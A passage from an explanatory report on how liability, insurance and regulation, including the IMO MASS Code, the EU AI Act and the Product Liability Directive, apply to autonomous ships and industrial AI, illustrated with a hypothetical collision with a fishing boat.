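| Master or operator ashore | They didn't take over | Two minutes was too short |
| Company running the shore centre | It gave one operator too many ships | The authorities had approved its staffing |
| Navigation supplier | It installed a worse model | The owner accepted the update |
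| Model developer | Its model missed the boat | The supplier should have tested the model at sea |
| Owner of the fishing boat | Nobody was keeping a lookout | The boat had no time to get clear |

In much of the world, a 1910 convention requires ships that collide to share the loss according to fault. If the collision was an accident or its cause is uncertain, each side bears its own loss. If an autonomous ship hit a fishing boat, the boat's lawyers would therefore look for a human mistake made before the voyage, such as failing to test a software update in encounters with small boats.

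Suppose a cargo ship collides with a fishing boat after a software update. The fishing boat's owner loses €2 million, and a court puts 80% of the fault on the cargo ship, so its owner pays €1.6 million. If the software contract caps the supplier's liability at €500,000, the shipowner still bears €1.1 million, even if the update caused the collision. Shipowners can usually limit their total liability according to the ship's tonnage, unless they intended the loss or were reckless. It is less clear whether a software supplier could limit its liability this way if the victims sued it directly.

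On land, blame usually falls first on the company that runs the plant, because it holds the permits and employs the staff. Blame can also fall on a supervisor who had little real control, a situation the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". An operator who has 50 seconds to approve each proposal is at high risk of being blamed this way.

### What the MASS Code covers

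IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) is the first worldwide set of rules for autonomous ships. It took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary supplement to the SOLAS safety convention.

The code's scope is narrower than its title suggests. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives a minimum size of 500 gross tonnage, and IMO (2026) describes the ships covered as large cargo ships that trade internationally. Several autonomous ships fall outside that description. Japan's ferry carries passengers, its three cargo ships sail between Japanese ports, and Yara Birkeland stays on the Norwegian coast. Governments can still choose to apply the code to such ships, and IMO invites them to apply it to smaller ones as far as practicable. The two uncrewed craft in the Lake Erie and North Sea collisions were under five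 metres long, far below the size limit.

The code is goal-based: it sets out what a ship has to achieve and leaves the design open. The goal for navigation is that it be safe. Under that goal are functional requirements, one of which is that people can override the navigation system from any place where they can control the ship. Under each requirement are expected performances. The override, for example, should be simple to use, independent of the system it controls, and immediate. A designer can meet these expectations with a physical switch, separate software or a method that hasn't been invented yet.

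The overall standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The code doesn't express this as a number, such as collisions per million miles, so each flag state (the country where a ship is registered) has to agree the criteria with whoever is seeking approval. Leaving the criteria open avoids fixing today's technology in law, but two flag states could accept quite different evidence for the same ship.

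Approval begins with a document called the concept of operations, which describes what the ship will do and how people and software divide the work. The applicant then takes the design through a risk assessment, preliminary approval, tests and final approval. If the concept changes later, the applicant must repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The code's example is a shore centre that is approved for one ship and takes on a second.

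The operational envelope applies to the ship as a whole, and each system on board has its own design domain. If fog puts a camera outside its domain but radar keeps the ship within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state and may continue. If the radar then fails and the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state its designers have defined and tested. If the fallback also fails, the crew or shore staff turn to contingency plans. The ship in the collision example may never have left its envelope, because nobody had recorded that the new model detected boats later than the old one.

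### A master who may be ashore

Every ship under the code has a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation in every mode. The master may work from a remote operations centre on land. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time, and each needs time to understand the ship's situation before taking command.

If there are "crew or persons on board", however, the master should be aboard too. A ship carrying only two technicians would therefore need a master as well, which would remove much of the saving from moving command ashore. The wording is awkward for rescues, because a crewless ship that picked up survivors would then have people aboard but no master. Under the rescue chapter, survivors are expected to communicate with the shore centre, so the rule presumably wasn't meant to apply to them.

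A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Its operators need qualifications at least equal to those that international rules require of seafarers, plus training in remote operation. Only one location can control the ship at a time, and a failure at the centre must not leave the ship in an unsafe state. If attackers get into the centre, staff should be able to cut its connection, and the ship should then enter a fallback state or pass to another control location.

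The people in charge must be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise its decisions, and intervene or override it. They should always be ready to take over, with ample time and enough information. The evidence on takeovers makes it doubtful that people can do this. The code doesn't limit how many ships one operator may supervise, but each flag state involved must approve the centre's staffing plan. An operator who is busy with other ships 40% of the time would struggle to show that they were always ready.

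The code can also help establish fault. Ships should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct remote operation and automated decisions. Flag states and accident investigators can ask for these records, but the code doesn't give the injured fishermen that right, so they would need a court order or the investigators' findings.

### Legal gaps

gCaptain lists the master's legal role, remote operators' responsibilities and liability among the questions that an earlier IMO review left unresolved. The code does a lot to settle the first two, but it doesn't determine who pays. At the session that adopted it, one state wanted the preamble to stress liability, including possible strict liability for highly autonomous ships, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Strict liability would make the shipowner pay without proof of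 carelessness. The adopted preamble doesn't mention it, and IMO's Legal Committee has a separate work plan.

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, published by the Centre for International Law in Singapore, also objects, based on a draft of the code, that a ship can't be autonomous, in the sense of acting without human intervention, if people must always oversee it. The adopted text reduces this conflict by defining autonomy as deciding on actions without intervention "under specified conditions". A ship can steer itself while a person keeps the power to stop it. But a function that needs somebody ready at every moment saves little labour, so the objection still matters in practice.

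Another objection concerns the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which gives ships a right of innocent passage through other countries' coastal waters. Passage isn't innocent if a ship harms the coastal state's security by collecting information. An autonomous ship records its surroundings continuously and may send the images to a centre in a third country. Friedman argues that a coastal state could treat even unintended collection as a threat. Conventional ships carry radar and cameras too, but they have less reason to send everything ashore. The code doesn't resolve the issue, and at the IMO session one state restated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships.

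Friedman also points out that UNCLOS defines marine pollution as something people introduce into the sea, so a spill that software caused might fall outside the definition. This problem seems less serious, because the definition covers pollution that people introduce "directly or indirectly", and a company that sends out a ship arguably does so indirectly. Separate conventions already make shipowners strictly liable for many oil spills, whether a person or software was steering.

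### When AI is high-risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed many of these duties.

The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), AI that only assists users or optimises performance doesn't automatically count as one if its failure creates no risk to health or safety. The rules probably apply to systems like those described earlier as follows.

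| AI system | Probable treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Shuts down a compressor in the gas supply when it overheats | High-risk |
| Schedules a town's water pumps | High-risk if it is a safety component, for example by protecting the supply |
| Bids a battery into the electricity market | Not high-risk |
| Adjusts valves on a butadiene column | Not on the critical-infrastructure list, which leaves out chemical production |
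| Brakes a driverless mine truck | Covered through machinery law |
| Steers a cargo ship | Covered, if at all, through marine equipment law |

An AI that optimises the compressor's speed is harder to classify. It is meant to improve output, but in the earlier example it ran the machine so close to its limit that accidents became ten times as likely. The owner would need to show that a failure of the AI creates no safety risk, which is much easier if an independent trip protects the compressor and the AI doesn't cause that trip to be needed more often.

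For a high-risk system, Article 14 of the Act requires a design that people can oversee effectively. The people assigned to it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

Under the EU AI Act, companies that use a high-risk AI system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system and generally keep its logs for at least six months, compared with 30 days under the MASS Code. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, so closed-loop control remains legal.

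These duties apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that the technical standards companies need to demonstrate compliance weren't ready. Cooley adds that if a supplier lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without the new duties until it makes a significant change to the design. A gas company could therefore install an older model in 2029 and never come under the new rules. For a learned controller, how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant change.

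### Machinery and defective software

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the machinery directive of 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers equipment such as factory robots and driverless mine trucks, but not seagoing ships. It requires an independent body to assess machine-learning safety components whose behaviour can evolve. Autonomous mobile machines must have a function that lets a supervisor receive information remotely and stop the machine or move it to a safe position.

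Until the 2026 amendment, a manufacturer of such a machine might have had to satisfy both the machinery regulation and the AI Act's high-risk rules. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, explains that manufacturers should in principle no longer need two separate assessments. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes that these requirements must reflect the AI Act's main obligations, but that the change creates no immediate duties for all machinery.

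Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) ties the 2 August 2028 compliance date to section A of the Act's first annex. The amendment moved machinery to section B, so a truck maker has to watch for the Commission's new machinery requirements rather than rely on that date. Cooley and White & Case, however, both list machinery among the products whose AI must comply from then.

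Unlike these rules, the EU's new Product Liability Directive is meant to compensate people harmed by defective products. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care, and can also be liable for a defect that an update introduces.

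If EU law governed the collision and the software was new enough, the two injured people could claim from the navigation supplier and possibly the model developer. They would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injuries. A court could order the companies to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect if one was likely and technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove. The €500,000 cap in the shipowner's contract wouldn't limit their claims.

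The directive would help the fishing boat's owner much less, because it covers only individuals and excludes property they use solely for work. Compensation for the €2 million loss would still depend on fault and contracts. Most damage from industrial AI, such as a ruined compressor or a day without production, falls outside the directive for the same reason. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability but dropped it in 2025.

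### Certified operators and proposed liability in the United States

US grid operators already work under binding rules that were written with people in mind. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, and a federal regulator approves and enforces them. The companies that balance the grid and operate transmission lines must act to keep the grid reliable and must staff real-time control positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

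An AI can't hold the certificate, but the standards don't prohibit automation, and protective relays and automatic generation control already act without approval. The company remains responsible for what its equipment does, so if an AI opened the wrong switch, the company couldn't transfer the violation to its supplier. This helps explain why PJM and ERCOT present AI as help for their operators. It also means that an AI could do most of a control room's work while certified staff remained legally responsible for decisions they barely had time to check.

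For language-model agents, the advice from security agencies in December 2025 is voluntary. Congress has considered making developers liable instead. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over harm those systems cause. Under the bill's text on congress.wiki, a person alleging a defective design generally has to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For example, if an agent raised a compressor's speed because of a stuck gauge, the claimant might argue that the developer should have made it check a second gauge.

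A newer proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in early December 2026, describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Under such a law, if an agent wrongly opened a valve and released gas, neighbours who breathed it might have a claim against the developer. The plant is the developer's customer, so it might not count as a third party, in which case any claim it had would still depend on its contract.

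### What insurers can price

Insurance determines whether victims get paid and whether a cautious owner will use the technology. A shipowner usually has one policy for damage to the ship and joins a mutual insurer, called a P&I club, for claims by other people. Both normally require the ship to keep its safety certificates and its approval from a classification society. An uncrewed ship that operates outside its approved conditions could therefore lose its insurance as well as its permission to sail.

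Insurance cover can also depend on why the software failed. Many marine policies exclude losses caused by someone using a computer to inflict harm, but cover ordinary malfunctions. The owner of the cargo ship is probably covered if it failed to detect the fishing boat because of a poor update, but might need separate cyber insurance if an attacker had altered the camera images. Without good records, it may be impossible to tell whether an update or an attack caused the failure.

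Insurers also have very little history for pricing autonomous ships. Suppose conventional ships of the same type have one serious collision in 100 ship-years, at an average cost of €5 million. The expected cost is then €50,000 a year for each ship. If autonomous ships have completed only four ship-years without a collision, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 0.75 collisions a year, which would put the expected cost at up to €3.75 million a year for each ship. Because four ship-years are too few to price from, an insurer would probably start from the conventional rate and protect itself by requiring certificates and surveys, excluding some risks and making the owner bear a larger share of each loss.

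On land, insurance may also exclude mistakes made by language-model agents. From January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, offered exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies. An existing policy may therefore stop covering an agent's mistakes when it is renewed, so a plant owner should check for such an exclusion before giving an agent write access.

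### Binding rules now, or experience first

IMO plans to gather experience with its code before making it compulsory. It expects to work on the binding version in 2028 and adopt it by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, IMO, 2026). Several delegations thought this schedule unrealistic and suggested 2036.

The case for waiting is that regulators have little operating data and could write the wrong requirements. A rule requiring two cameras, for instance, might prevent the use of a better sensor. Some delegations warned against unintended barriers, and others said that developing countries lack the expertise to oversee these ships. The EU's postponement also shows that a legal deadline can be delayed when the technical standards companies need to meet it are not ready.

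A voluntary period produces useful evidence only if operators report their failures as well as their successes. In May 2026, the IMO working group ran out of time to discuss how to collect that evidence, and the committee left the framework for its December session. The voluntary code therefore took effect without an agreed reporting form. One Sea, an industry alliance, proposed standard data collection and strict timelines. DNV notes that IMO doesn't have to finish the experience phase before it adopts the binding code, so it could adopt that code before the evidence has been collected.

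Waiting also has risks for people who never agreed to take part in the experiment, such as the crew of the fishing boat. Their protection depends for now on which flag the other ship flies and how strictly that country applies a voluntary code. At the IMO session, the Cook Islands also asked how seafarers who lose their jobs, particularly those from developing countries, would find other work, a problem that a safety code can't solve.

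Governments could require logging, incident reporting, an independent override and a named master now, without waiting for years of data. Investigators already know they need records of what the software detected and decided, and an override is inadequate if it fails along with the system it controls. Limits on how many ships one operator may supervise, or how often a system may miss a small boat, need evidence from real voyages, and compulsory reporting would be the quickest way to get it.
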